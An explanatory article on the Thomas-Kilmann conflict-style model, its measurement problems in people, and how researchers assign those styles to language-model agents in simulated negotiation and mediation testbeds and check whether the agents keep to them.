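# Thomas-Kilmann conflict styles in language-model agents that negotiate and mediate

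## What are the five conflict styles, and what do they measure in people?

The Thomas-Kilmann model sorts the ways people behave when their wishes clash into five conflict styles: competing, collaborating, compromising, avoiding and accommodating. Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann, two American management researchers, published a questionnaire based on it in 1974, and trainers and teachers still use it. Since 2025 researchers have also assigned the styles to AI agents in simulated disputes and measured how the talks change.

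In a negotiation, two or more parties who want different things talk until they find terms they all accept, or until they give up. A party can be a person, an organisation or an agent. Talks that end without agreement are an impasse. A party's fallback is whatever it can still do after an impasse. For example, a tenant who can't reach agreement with a landlord over a deposit may go to a small claims court. A good fallback lets a party turn down a poor offer. In mediation, a third party called the mediator helps the others reach agreement but, unlike a judge, cannot impose one.

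A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with a role, a memory of what has happened so far, and turns to speak. To simulate the deposit dispute, a researcher tells one copy of the model that it is the tenant and another that it is the landlord, gives both the facts of the case, and lets them write to each other.

### The grid

*Conflict Styles of Men and Women at Six Organization Levels* (Thomas, Thomas and Schaubhut, 2008) defines conflict as a situation in which people's concerns, the things they care about, appear incompatible. It describes what a person then tries to do along two dimensions. Assertiveness is how far the person tries to satisfy their own concerns, and cooperativeness is how far they try to satisfy the concerns of others. The dimensions are independent, so a person can be high on both or low on both, which a single scale from tough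 to soft would not allow. Four of the five styles are at the corners of the resulting grid, and compromising is in the middle.

Suppose a landlord has returned $400 of a former tenant's $1,200 deposit and wants to keep the other $800 because of a stained carpet.

| Style | Assertiveness | Cooperativeness | What the tenant might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | high | low | "Pay me the $800 by Friday or I'm filing in small claims court." |
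| Collaborating | high | high | "I need the money for my next flat and you need a clean carpet before viewings. If I pay a cleaner this week, will you return the $800?" |
| Compromising | middle | middle | "Let's split it. You keep $400 and I get $400." |
| Avoiding | low | low | "I can't deal with this now. Let's leave it." |
| Accommodating | low | high | "If the carpet cost you that much, keep the $800." |

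Kilmann (2011), in *Celebrating 40 Years with the TKI Assessment*, explains the layout with a pie. Competing, compromising and accommodating lie on one diagonal, along which the parties divide a pie of fixed size. The $800 goes to the tenant, is split between the two, or goes to the landlord. Collaborating lies off that diagonal because it requires a bigger pie. The tenant in the table enlarges the pie by offering a carpet cleaned in time for viewings, which may cost the tenant little and be worth a good deal to the landlord. When a dispute has only one dimension, such as whether an hourly wage should be $12 or $16, Kilmann thinks trying to collaborate may be a waste of time.

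The definition of a style is ambiguous. Thomas and colleagues define each style by what a person attempts, while Kilmann prefers to judge it afterwards by who got what they needed, because intentions are hard to see. A tenant who demands the full $800 and gets nothing, for example, has competed by the first definition but looks accommodating by the second. An experiment on how a style affects the outcome has to use the first definition, because the second already includes the outcome.

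A person's conflict style is also separate from how politely they use it. Kilmann imagines a colleague who tells the others they have no choice but to sit down and share their deepest concerns. This colleague is collaborating by definition, but will probably come across as a bully.

Some evidence suggests that people perceive the two dimensions as separate. Kilmann and Thomas (1977), in *Developing a Forced-Choice Measure of Conflict-Handling Behavior*, describe an earlier study in which 150 people negotiated and then rated their opponents. They judged opponents more favourably when the opponents' reported behaviour was more cooperative (a correlation of 0.61). Assertive behaviour correlated with seeing the opponent as dynamic (0.45), but had no significant link to judging the opponent favourably.

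### From the managerial grid to the questionnaire

Two management theorists, Robert Blake and Jane Mouton, introduced the grid in 1964, before the questionnaire existed. They called it the managerial grid, and its axes were concern for people and concern for production. Health Education England's *Conflict Modes* (2023) lists the five management styles they derived from it: impoverished, country club, produce or perish, middle of the road, and team. These correspond roughly to avoiding, accommodating, competing, compromising and collaborating in the later model. Thomas reinterpreted concern for production as assertiveness and concern for people as cooperativeness.

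Blake and Mouton also had a test for conflict behaviour, with one statement for each of the five styles. Respondents picked the statement that fitted them best or, in later versions, ranked all five. Kilmann, in *A Brief History of the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument*, recalls that over 90% of managers put themselves highest on collaborating and lowest on avoiding, while their subordinates experienced them very differently. Kilmann sells the questionnaire that replaced this test, so his account is not neutral. Psychologists call this problem social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

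Thomas and Kilmann used a forced-choice format, asking respondents to choose between statements that sounded about equally desirable, so that neither choice would be more flattering. They wrote ten statements for each style, had 33 graduate students rate how desirable each one sounded, and paired statements from different styles whose ratings were almost identical. When 35 professionals tried the first version, seven of the 30 pairs drew lopsided answers, so Thomas and Kilmann replaced those pairs.

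The finished questionnaire has 30 pairs of statements, and respondents choose the statement in each pair that is more typical of their behaviour. In one pair, for example, they choose between holding firmly to their own goals (competing) and looking for a middle way (compromising). Each style is paired three times with each of the other four, so its score, the number of times the respondent chose it, runs from 0 to 12. Xicom published the questionnaire in 1974 with comparison figures from 339 managers. A later publisher replaced these in 2007 with figures from 8,000 people, and according to Kilmann the norms barely changed.

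Forced choice mostly removed social desirability bias from the average answers of a group. Kilmann and Thomas had 29 students rate the desirability of the statements and 86 others answer the questionnaire. Desirability accounted for about 17% of the variance in average scores across the five styles, compared with more than 90% in three older tests. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from a correlation over only five points, one per style. The comparison over all 30 pairs of statements is more reliable, and there desirability accounted for 4% of the variance, compared with more than 80% in the older tests.

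The result was much worse for individuals. Respondents who described themselves flatteringly on separate scales also rated themselves as more collaborating, on both the new questionnaire and the old ones. Kilmann and Thomas admitted that their test was no better than the others at preventing this. They suggested that self-confident people may really collaborate more, but they could not use their data to distinguish real collaboration from flattering self-description. Kilmann's later statement that respondents now have to disclose candidly how they behave is stronger than this evidence supports.

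### Why the scores rank styles within one person

Each of the 30 forced-choice pairs gives one point to one style, so everybody's five scores add up to 30, and a higher score for one style leaves fewer points for the others. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. In the sample of 2,400 American employees that Thomas and colleagues analysed, the averages were 7.35 for compromising, 6.45 for collaborating, 6.02 for avoiding, 5.39 for accommodating and 4.78 for competing.

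Such scores are well suited to ranking the styles within one person, which is what Thomas and Kilmann wanted, but much less suited to comparing people. A tenant who quarrels with someone every day and another who does so twice a year get the same score for competing, say 8, if they lean towards it in the same proportion. A low score for competing is also ambiguous, because the person may seldom compete or may compete fairly often but use the other styles even more.

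Thomas and colleagues defend the forced-choice format. On questionnaires where people rate each style separately, the five ratings tend to rise and fall together, probably because some people give high ratings throughout and some have more conflict in their lives. Forced choice removes this shared variation, which makes it better for measuring the mix of a person's behaviour but worse for measuring how assertive the person is in absolute terms. The group comparisons by Thomas and colleagues are therefore comparisons of the mix, including their finding that men scored higher than women on competing by about a third of a standard deviation.

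The scores are also only moderately stable. When students retook the questionnaire four weeks later, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.68, depending on the style.

### Does it describe how people behave?

In 1977 Kilmann and Thomas called their evidence on real behaviour tentative and asked for more studies. *Predictive Validity of the MODE Conflict Instrument* (Kabanoff, 1987) was one of the first to test directly whether scores on the questionnaire, then called MODE, predict behaviour. Sixty-three MBA students filled in the questionnaire and several personality tests. A year later Kabanoff compared their scores with ratings of how much each student had been seen to use the five styles during that year, and found little association. Several of the personality tests did correlate with the ratings, so it is hard to dismiss the result by calling the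 ratings noise. However, the sample was small, and the study could have missed a modest link.

Other studies support self-reports somewhat more. In *Measuring Conflict Management Styles*, Ben-Yoav and Banai had 133 business students rate themselves and their team-mates during a management game, using both the Thomas-Kilmann questionnaire and a second one. Self-ratings and team-mates' ratings agreed better on competing and avoiding with the Thomas-Kilmann questionnaire, and better on collaborating and compromising with the other. *A theory-based measure of conflict management strategies in the workplace* (2001) reports a negotiation among 78 psychology students in which self-reports on a Dutch questionnaire matched what opponents and observers saw for forcing, yielding and problem solving (similar to competing, accommodating and collaborating), but not for avoiding.

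In *Predicting conflict acts using behavior and style measures*, Davis, Schoenfeld and Flores (2018) asked college students to recall what they had done in everyday conflicts. Questions about specific behaviour predicted those acts better than questions about style. So people seem to know something about how they handle conflict, but a Thomas-Kilmann profile is a weak basis for predicting what a given person will do.

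Compromising is the least reliably measured of the five styles. In *Comparison of Four Instruments Measuring Conflict Behavior*, Thomas and Kilmann (1978) gave 86 students four questionnaires meant to measure the same styles. Scores for competing correlated moderately across the questionnaires (0.34 to 0.59), but scores for compromising correlated weakly or not at all (−0.07 to 0.24), so a person who came out as a compromiser on one test was hardly more likely to do so on another. This is partly because some items described splitting the difference, while others described trading favours or pushing one's own case until it threatened the relationship.

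It is also doubtful that compromising belongs in the middle of the grid. Kabanoff (1989), in *Conflict Management Styles*, reviewed research in which people saw compromise as highly cooperative but only moderately assertive, which would move it towards accommodating. Competitive people tended to see it as weakness. *A Test of the Motivations Underlying Choice of Conflict Strategies* found that concern for oneself and concern for the other party were related to dominating and obliging (competing and accommodating) much as the grid predicts, but the results for avoiding, compromising and integrating (collaborating) did not fit its predictions. However, the Dutch questionnaire performed well statistically both with and without compromising, so a carefully worded scale can apparently treat it as a separate style.

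Kilmann holds that people use only one style at a time and that each person habitually uses some styles more than others. *Constructive conflict at work* (1999), which covers two field studies and a simulated negotiation, contradicts the first claim. People frequently combined problem solving with forcing, either in sequence or at the same time, and forcing followed by problem solving gave the best results for the organisation. The questionnaire cannot settle the disagreement because respondents must choose one option from each pair, even if they would do both.

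Studies that start from observed behaviour do not always find five categories either. In *Substantive and relational effectiveness of organizational conflict behavior*, observers watched 103 Dutch nurse managers handle the same staged conflict and scored seven kinds of behaviour. Controlling the process of the discussion, which is not one of the five styles, mattered most for settling the substance of the conflict.

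Everyone can use all five styles, and the value of each depends on the situation and on the user's skill, according to a 2018 MIT course handout on the questionnaire. Thomas and Kilmann never claimed that a person has a single style or that one style is best. In Kilmann's account, competing suits an issue that matters much more to oneself than to the other side, and accommodating suits the reverse. Compromising will do when the issue matters somewhat to both and time is short. Collaborating has the most requirements: time, trust, manageable stress and more than one thing to trade.

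Scores also depend on the situation people have in mind. In a study that Kilmann and Thomas cite, students answered with their teachers in mind and reported more avoiding than any group that had answered about people in general. The standard instructions don't specify a situation, even though Kilmann writes in *An Overview of the TKI Assessment Tool* that people's behaviour in conflict often differs greatly between settings.

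### From a tendency to an order

A questionnaire score describes a mix of tendencies. The average respondent in the sample of 2,400 spread the 30 choices fairly evenly over the five styles. Researchers instead tell a language-model agent to use one style, such as competing or avoiding, for the whole dispute. They do this in the prompt, the written instruction the model receives before it speaks. Kabanoff's 1987 finding is much less relevant here, because nobody is trying to predict the agent's behaviour from its answers about itself. It matters more whether the agent follows the instruction. Defining the styles is still a problem, since whoever writes the prompt has to decide what counts as compromising and whether an agent told to compete may also stop to solve a problem.

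## How is a style given to a language-model agent?

Researchers give an agent a conflict style by adding an instruction to its prompt, which also contains the agent's role, the case and the dialogue so far. An agent without the instruction, called a default agent, serves as the comparison.

Three testbeds (collections of cases with rules for acting them out) give agents Thomas-Kilmann styles. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentMediation, which re-enacts Chinese civil disputes to study what makes mediation succeed. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators on negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested them on real public disputes rewritten under fictional names. ProMediate and SoCRATES use the styles mainly to vary how hard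 the mediator's job is, which may be why neither uses all five.

| | AgentMediation | ProMediate | SoCRATES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 330 | 6 | 40 |
| Parties per case | 2 to 6 | 3 to 6 | 2 when a style is in use |
| Styles | all five | competing, avoiding, accommodating | competing, avoiding, accommodating |
| Who gets the style | one random party, or every party | every party | every party |
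| What tells a party its interests | the case description | a private ranking of the options on each issue | private stances, a fallback, and 100 points spread over the issues |
| Model playing the parties | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

### From a court record to an opening statement

In one AgentMediation case, Sun agreed in August 2009 to transfer the right to use a government-managed public flat to Gong for 6,700 yuan per square metre. Gong paid and took possession, but a dispute delayed the paperwork. In 2023 the local government halted all such transfers, so the contract could not be completed, and in June Sun sued to get the flat back. The two sides then had to settle how much money Gong should receive. In the real mediation, officials inspected the flat, studied the prices of similar private homes and suggested 20,000 yuan per square metre. Both sides accepted,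 and Sun withdrew the lawsuit.

The record comes from a database released by the Supreme People's Court of China. The database leaves out the talks to protect privacy, so the simulation has to generate them. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort each record into a short brief, a list of parties, a list of facts, the points of contention and the relevant laws, then checked the results by hand. The converted version of this case mentions the inspection and the market research but omits the 20,000 yuan figure and the outcome, so the simulated mediator has to come up with its own price.

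A run then goes through five stages:

1. Every agent receives the brief.
2. The mediator and the parties introduce themselves and state their claims.
3. The mediator receives the list of facts, which stands in for an investigation, and writes a first proposal with its legal basis.
4. The parties and the mediator bargain over the proposal for up to five rounds. A party can agree, refuse or suggest something else.
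5. The mediator writes a final proposal.

Each party then says whether it accepts the final proposal, rejects it or is undecided. The run counts as a success only if every party accepts.

The style is part of the party's role. Chen and colleagues define each style by a high, moderate or low level of assertiveness and of cooperativeness, plus a short gloss. Competing, for example, means "prioritizing self-interest and often dominating others", and accommodating means putting the others' interests first. The paper includes these definitions and the full scoring prompts, but not the instruction that the parties receive. The omission matters because an instruction to dominate Sun would probably make Gong ruder than an instruction to hold firm on the price, though both fit the definition of competing. As Kilmann's example of the bullying collaborator showed, style and politeness are separate,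 and a loosely worded prompt can change both at once.

Suppose Gong is given the style. The lines below are invented examples, not output from AgentMediation. The middle column is for stage 2, and the last column is for stage 4, after the mediator has proposed a refund of 15,000 yuan per square metre.

| Gong's style | Illustrative opening statement | Illustrative reply to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
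| None (default agent) | "I paid in full in 2009. If I have to give up the flat, I want a refund that reflects today's prices." | "That's still low. Could we say 18,000?" |
| Competing | "I kept my side of the deal. Sun pays today's full market price or we let the judge decide." | "No. My figure hasn't changed." |
| Collaborating | "Neither of us caused the policy change. I need enough to buy a similar home. Sun, how soon do you need this one back?" | "I could take a bit less if I can stay until I've found somewhere. Would that give you time to raise the money?" |
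| Compromising | "I paid 6,700 and prices have gone up a lot. Let's settle somewhere in between." | "I wanted 20,000 and Sun wants 10,000, so fine, 15,000." |
| Avoiding | "I'd rather not get into the price today. The policy might change again." | "I need time to think. Can we come back to this?" |
| Accommodating | "I know this is hard on Sun. I'd like a fair refund, but I'll fit in with what Sun can afford." | "If 15,000 is too much for Sun, I'd take 10,000." |

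Chen and colleagues assign styles in two ways. In the one-party condition, they pick a party at random, give it the style and leave the others as default agents. In the all-party condition, every party gets the same style. One styled party is half of the parties in Sun and Gong's dispute but only a sixth in the largest cases, so the one-party condition is a much stronger intervention in some cases than in others. Chen and colleagues also built a module that lets an agent reconsider its style after each turn, but switched it off for the main experiments to keep the style fixed.

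### Private preferences and private thoughts

In AgentMediation, the model infers Gong's interests from the brief, whereas ProMediate states each party's interests explicitly. In one ProMediate case, a hospital has paid $1.5 million and $2.5 million to settle two lawsuits over drugs, and a five-member committee has to write a new drug policy. One issue is whether doctors must consult a colleague before prescribing outside their specialty. One party's private instructions rank keeping the present system first and voluntary consultation second, and rule out the strictest form of mandatory consultation. Liu and colleagues load a ranking like this into each agent's memory before the talks begin.

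ProMediate also has no fixed order of speakers. At each turn the mediator first decides whether to step in, and if it does, the parties miss that turn. Otherwise every party privately generates a few candidate thoughts of fewer than 15 words each. Another prompt scores how motivated each party is to speak, using criteria such as relevance and timing, and the most motivated party voices its thought. The style is applied at the thinking step, where the prompt restates the agent's assigned persona.

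In ProMediate, a style can affect who speaks as well as what they say, so an avoiding party could in principle stay quiet. In SoCRATES the parties speak in a fixed order, and in AgentMediation's sample transcript the mediator calls on each party in turn. Gong, if given the avoiding style, would have to say something every time and could avoid the issue only by changing the subject or stalling. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because ProMediate gives the whole group the same style and someone is always the most motivated to speak.

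The ProMediate prompt also softens every style. It lets agents adjust their persona if this helps them reach their goal, and it describes them all, including the competing ones, as "willing to make compromises and find a middle ground". Liu and colleagues wanted recognisable styles without extreme behaviour, and they accept that a competing agent will sometimes cooperate. Their competing condition is therefore a fairly mild test of competing. A compromising condition would also be hard to add, since the default agents already have an instruction to compromise.

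The same label can also cover different behaviour. Avoiding means withdrawing from the conflict in AgentMediation, but in ProMediate it means sidestepping the contentious topics and settling the easier ones first. A ProMediate version of Gong might say "let's agree on a moving date and leave the price for later", and could well end up with a deal. An accommodating party in AgentMediation puts the others' interests ahead of its own, while in ProMediate it is receptive to other views and cooperates when necessary, which is close to collaborating. A result for avoiding or accommodating in one testbed is therefore weak evidence about the same style in the other.

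SoCRATES returns to the stronger definitions. Its scenarios come from a chain of language models. One searches the web for a real dispute, such as the planned closure of a New York hospital. Another rewrites it as a negotiation between two parties, in this case an invented hospital operator and regulator. The rewritten case has up to four issues, each with a short list of options. The model gives each party a position on every issue, a fallback, and 100 points divided among the issues according to how much each matters to that party. Yun and colleagues then run the case three times with default agents and no mediator, and keep it only if all three runs end in an impasse.

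SoCRATES keeps only disputes that default agents failed to settle without help, so adding an obstructive style can do much less damage there. AgentMediation has no such filter, so an obstructive style can prevent settlements that default agents would have reached.

During a run, each SoCRATES party writes a private thought of up to two sentences and then its public turn. The talks end when everyone agrees, when someone walks out, or after 100 turns. To impose a style, Yun and colleagues append one instruction to the case background. The competing, avoiding and accommodating versions of a case differ only in that instruction. In the party prompt, they also instruct the agent to fully embody its conflict style, whereas ProMediate lets the agent drop it. But the same prompt gives every agent the goal of getting the best possible outcome for itself, which conflicts with the accommodating agents'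 earlier instruction to put others first.

### Who else can read the instruction?

If the mediator can read that Gong has an avoiding style, it can ask Gong directly about the price straight away. If not, it has to notice that Gong keeps changing the subject. These are different tests, and the second is closer to real mediation.

In ProMediate, the style appears only in the prompt that produces the parties' private thoughts, so the mediator does not receive it. The mediator and the parties share a background text that covers the scenario, participants, issues and options.

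The SoCRATES paper leaves unclear whether the mediator is told the parties' conflict styles. Yun and colleagues define the background, which the mediator sees, as including the parties' "strategic posture", their term for conflict style. They also list what is hidden from the mediator (each party's persona, stances and preferences), and the style is not on that list. This suggests that the mediator knows the style from the start, but the printed prompts suggest otherwise. The party prompt has separate slots for the background and the style instruction, while the two mediator prompts have a slot for the scenario and none for the style. If the program fills those slots as printed, the mediator sees the style only if the scenario text contains it. The prompts are probably closer to what the program does than the formal definitions are, but they don't settle the question. The same uncertainty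 applies to the language model that scores agreement, whose prompt has the same scenario slot.

If the style instructions are in a background that both agents see, Gong could learn that Sun has also been told to compete, and might take a harder position before Sun says anything. ProMediate avoids this because it gives each agent's persona only to that agent.

### Why the style moves the concessions but not the interests

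A style instruction influences the choices that a party's interests leave open. Gong wants a large refund, but this doesn't determine the opening demand, the size of each concession, when to walk away or whether to explain why the money matters. The model has learned from a lot of human writing how domineering people and obliging people talk, so an instruction to be one or the other makes it more likely to talk that way.

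Chen and colleagues print a sample transcript in which the agents abandon their stated limits. A farmer called Jian was minding Zhang's sheep when they ate treated corn outside a shed belonging to Jiang, and 34 of them died. Zhang opens by demanding the full 50,000 yuan and says he cannot accept less. Jian says that 10,000 is his absolute limit, and Jiang will go no higher than 1,000. By the end, Jian has agreed to pay 23,500 and Jiang 6,500, and Zhang has accepted both figures. None of these limits was in the case description; the model made them up. An agent that gives up its limits this readily should be easy to push towards tougher or gentler bargaining with a few extra words in its prompt.

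Comparing styles is useful only if each party's interests stay fixed. Suppose Gong has 100 points, 80 for the refund and 20 for being able to stay in the flat for another year. Under deal A, Gong gets the full refund but has to leave next month, which is worth 80 points. Under deal B, Gong gets half the refund and can stay the year, which is worth 40 + 20 = 60. An accommodating Gong who signs B to please Sun gives up 20 points, and a researcher can attribute that loss to the style because the points themselves haven't changed. SoCRATES keeps each party's points and positions the same across the three styles, and ProMediate does the same with its rankings.

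AgentMediation separates a party's style from its goal less cleanly. It has no points or rankings that fix a party's interests, so an instruction to put Sun's interests first comes close to giving Gong a new goal. It is also unclear whether the style applies when a party decides whether to accept a proposal. The prompt for that decision contains the case, the dialogue, the proposal, the party's name and an instruction to reflect on its true concerns and interests, but it has no visible slot for the style. The program may supply the style in a standing instruction that the paper does not show. If it doesn't, a default agent decides on the offer after reading what Gong said in the competing style.

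### Other ways to make an agent tough or gentle

An alternative is to change what the agent wants. If the refund were worth 30 points and staying were worth 70, Gong would get 30 from deal A and 85 from deal B, and would gladly sign B. The transcript alone might look just like the accommodating Gong's, but this Gong would have sacrificed nothing. Changing the point values is therefore a good way to study how priorities affect a deal, but not what a user loses because of the agent's style.

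A more ambitious version would build the grid itself into the payoffs. Chen and colleagues use the letters α and β for assertiveness and cooperativeness, though only as labels for high, moderate and low. One could take them literally and have Gong maximise

U = αG + βS

where G is what a deal is worth to Gong and S is what it is worth to Sun. Competing would be α = 1 and β = 0, and accommodating the reverse. Collaborating would be 1 and 1, compromising ½ and ½, and avoiding 0 and 0.

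Defining a style by a formula that values outcomes works for competing and accommodating but not for the other three styles. The compromising formula is exactly half the collaborating one, so agents using them would rank every possible deal in the same order and choose the same one. An avoiding Gong would value every outcome at zero, including no deal, and would have no reason to talk or to leave. A collaborator asks questions and looks for terms nobody has mentioned yet, while a compromiser aims for the midpoint. A prompt can describe this difference in how they search for a deal, but a formula that only ranks finished deals can't.

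Personality prompts are closer to style prompts, since they also leave the party's interests unchanged. Yun and colleagues use two kinds. One sets how emotionally reactive a party is, from 0 (composed) to 1 (volatile). The other gives it an American, Chinese or Korean cultural profile, based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national values such as individualism. Both go into the party's private profile, which the mediator cannot see. A trait is a less direct instruction than a style, because the model has to work out what it implies for the dispute. A volatile Gong might storm out, or might shout for a while and then take the first offer. An "agreeable" Gong could make large concessions or merely sound pleasant. Traits are useful for studying how a mediator copes with angry people. SoCRATES varies one thing at a time, so it has no party that is both competing and volatile,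 although in real disputes the two presumably often occur together.

The third option is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the style. To make a competing Gong this way, a researcher would need many transcripts of people competing, and each style would need its own trained copy of the model. None of the three testbeds does this. A trained-in style would probably last better through a long negotiation, since it wouldn't depend on an instruction many pages back in the prompt. But the training could change the model's fluency or its grasp of the law, and then a comparison with the default agent would no longer isolate the effect of the style.

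A style prompt is easy to add, and removing it restores the original agent exactly. But the prompt is only a small part of the model's input, and the case, the party's goals and the growing dialogue also influence its next turn. An instruction to compete must also overcome the habits of a chat model trained to be helpful and agreeable.

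## Do agents keep to the style they are given?

Style fidelity is how closely an agent's behaviour matches the style in its prompt. Suppose a researcher tells Gong, the buyer in the dispute over the Chinese flat, to compete. Gong may still bargain just as a default agent would. The style may appear only in tone, as when Gong calls an offer an insult and then accepts it. Or it may fade, with Gong holding firm for ten turns and then bargaining like a default agent.

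If an agent never adopts its assigned style, or soon drops it, the style's measured effect will usually be too small. If the style shows only in the agent's tone, the effect can look too large, because some scores count tone. ProMediate, for example, bases each consensus score on five ratings, one of which covers cooperative tone and openness to compromise, so a party could raise the score by being more polite without giving anything up.

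### What human raters checked

Liu and colleagues asked people whether ProMediate's conversations showed the intended style. Sixty master's students in computer science rated 200 conversations. Three students rated each one, and the average rating was 3.87 out of 5 (95% confidence interval 3.69 to 4.04). In a smaller check, twelve student volunteers rated 60 conversations, and the average was 3.61.

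The target score on this scale is 4, which means that the style is evident and well integrated. A 3 means that it is present but not dominant, and a 5 that it is so strong that the conversation feels one-dimensional. The average of 3.87 is therefore close to what Liu and colleagues wanted. But a mixture of overdone and barely visible styles could give the same average, and they don't break it down by style. The standard deviation of 0.24 seems too small for such a mixture, but it is probably a spread between averages of some kind. If it were the spread across 200 conversations, the confidence interval would be about five times narrower than the published one.

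A bigger problem is that the raters knew which style to look for. Their guide defined competing as everyone being firm, and accommodating as people being willing to listen to others. Almost any polite negotiation between chat models would pass as accommodating by that definition. The guide also has no category for default agents, so there is no baseline score for an ordinary conversation. The raters judged whole snippets of conversation, so one very stubborn party could earn a good competing score for a group in which the others gave way. A stricter test would hide the label and ask raters to identify each party's style.

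Yun and colleagues ran a test of this stricter kind on SoCRATES, but for emotional reactivity rather than conflict style. Crowdworkers read two conversations that differed only in how reactive one party was meant to be, and picked the more reactive one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The majority choice was right in 87.2% of 160 pairs when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties, and in 70.4% with Qwen3-30B, the weakest of the seven models tested. So the same instruction can be much easier to detect in one model's conversations than in another's.

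SoCRATES did not test conflict style, and relied instead on earlier work by Liu and colleagues (ProMediate) and by Chen and colleagues (AgentMediation). The evidence from those papers does not transfer easily. In ProMediate, Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, with milder definitions of the styles and permission to adjust them. AgentMediation used DeepSeek-V3, an older model than the DeepSeek-V3.2 used in SoCRATES. It is still an assumption that DeepSeek-V3.2 will put the other side's interests first when its prompt says so.

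Yun and colleagues could probably test this with data they already have. Their scoring model records each party's position on an issue whenever the issue comes up, so they could measure how far accommodating parties move from their starting positions and compare that with how far default agents move.

### The pull towards collaborating

A style instruction has to change what a model does by default, and some evidence suggests that models lean towards collaborating. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Indonesians on everyday dilemmas. Pancasila is Indonesia's state philosophy, whose five principles cover religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice.

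The researchers found 1,834 dilemmas in news articles from 2024, and GPT-4o turned each one into a short scenario with four possible actions. GPT-4o-mini labelled every action with one of the five Thomas-Kilmann styles. In 92.3% of the dilemmas, the four actions had four different labels. The researchers collected five answers to each dilemma from a group of 185 Indonesians. They tested 50 models on the same multiple-choice questions, then removed the options and had models write their own answers, which GPT-4o-mini sorted into the five styles.

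People chose collaborating more than any other style, but their answers were spread fairly widely over all five. Most models overwhelmingly chose collaborating in their written answers, often more than 75% of the time. GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max favored it most strongly and seldom compromised or avoided the problem. SeaLLMs-v3-7B and Sahabat-AI, which their developers adapted to Southeast Asian and Indonesian languages, avoided and competed more, which brought them closer to the human answers. Supryadi and colleagues attribute this to the regional training, but both models are also much smaller than the leading ones, which could explain part of the difference.

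The 75% figure probably exaggerates the gap between models and people, for a few reasons:

- People had to pick one of four actions, and usually at least one style was not on offer. The models could write anything. A written answer has room to hear everyone out, enforce the rule and offer help, and a classifier may well call that collaborating.
- A language model did the classifying. If GPT-4o-mini tends to read constructive prose as collaborating, the share goes up.
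- The prompt told the models to answer as an Indonesian citizen guided by Pancasila, and a reminder of national unity may itself encourage collaborating.

When given the same prompt with the four options restored, GPT-5.4 chose the most popular human answer, or one tied for it, in 71% of the dilemmas. The gap between the model and people looks much smaller on this measure, though matching the most popular answer is not the same as reproducing the spread of human answers.

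Even a weaker tendency to collaborate would matter for experiments on conflict style. An instruction to compete would have to change the model's usual behavior a lot, while an instruction to collaborate might change very little. If a researcher found no difference between default agents and agents told to collaborate, they could not tell whether the instruction had failed or the default agents were already collaborating.

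### Solving a negotiation or imitating a negotiator

Recommending a fair solution to someone else's dilemma is easier than making a concession. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), agents with no assigned conflict style almost never reached agreement.

Andric distinguishes between a solver, which looks for the best move, and a sampler, which imitates the range of things people plausibly do, including hesitating, conceding late and accepting an imperfect deal. A simulated dispute needs samplers, but developers train models largely to give correct answers, and a model that solves well isn't necessarily good at sampling.

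In Andric's simulations, five agents negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns. On each turn, one agent reads its private priorities and limits, chooses to support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave, and gives a short reason. If issues remain open at the end, a public authority decides them. A fixed rule, rather than an LLM judge, classifies how each run ends. A run counts as an agreement only if at least two parties make sustained concessions near the end or support is almost unanimous.

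With the ordinary prompt, 314 of 315 runs across four families of models ended without agreement. Andric had switched on the models' reasoning mode, in which they generate private reasoning before answering, in 135 of these runs, and none of those reached agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on all 225 of its turns in each of the three scenarios.

DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning looked much more lifelike. In a scenario about rationing electricity, at least one agent moved from resisting to conceding or supporting in 14 of the 15 runs, and each run took a different course. Even so, all 15 ended without agreement. Varied, natural-sounding talk is therefore poor evidence that a simulation is faithful, and so are human ratings of naturalness.

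One objection is that refusing to settle may have been sensible, since the authority would step in without penalty and the agents had no points to lose. Andric replies with simple scripted negotiators that played one of the scenarios under the same rules. Those programmed to concede as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. This proves that agreement was possible, but without payoffs it can't show that agreement was in the parties' interests. Andric's stronger evidence is that the models nearly always reached the same outcome, whereas people in negotiations of this kind sometimes settle and sometimes don't.

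The outcome also depended heavily on whether agents kept notes, which is unrelated to conflict style. When Andric had each agent keep short private notes on concessions and open issues, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement, nearly all of them by compromise. Giving agents a ready-made summary of who had softened did not have this effect, and every turn in those tests was a counter-proposal.

A default agent is therefore not a neutral baseline. It may look collaborative when it gives advice but stubborn when it has its own position to defend, and a change to its memory can turn deadlock into routine compromise. The measured effect of a style depends on how default agents behave in that testbed. If they already refuse every offer, for example, an instruction to compete can change almost nothing.

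### Tone without concessions

A style can be obvious in an agent's wording without affecting its concessions. The closest test of this uses personality traits rather than conflict styles. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave an agent a high or low level of one of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and had it talk to an agent with no personality prompt. The four tasks were small talk, a negotiation, a joint ranking exercise and a conversation with someone upset. In the negotiation, the agent with the trait played a buyer who demanded a full refund, and the other agent played a seller who wanted a bad review removed.

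The buyers' traits showed in their vocabulary. Highly agreeable agents used more than twice as many positive-emotion words as disagreeable ones, and the gap was the same in the negotiation as in small talk. On two broader measures, a trained classifier and an LLM judge, the traits were harder to tell apart in the negotiation than in small talk. Apparently the task made the agents behave more alike despite their different vocabulary.

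Highly agreeable buyers also made larger concessions, giving up more than 40% of the refund by the end, while disagreeable buyers mostly gave up less than 10%. The evidence for other traits was weaker. Buyers high in openness wrote slightly longer sentences than those low in it, but neither group reached any agreements. Extraverted agents agreed more often than introverted ones in the ranking exercise (80% against 40%) but less often in the negotiation (10% against 20%).

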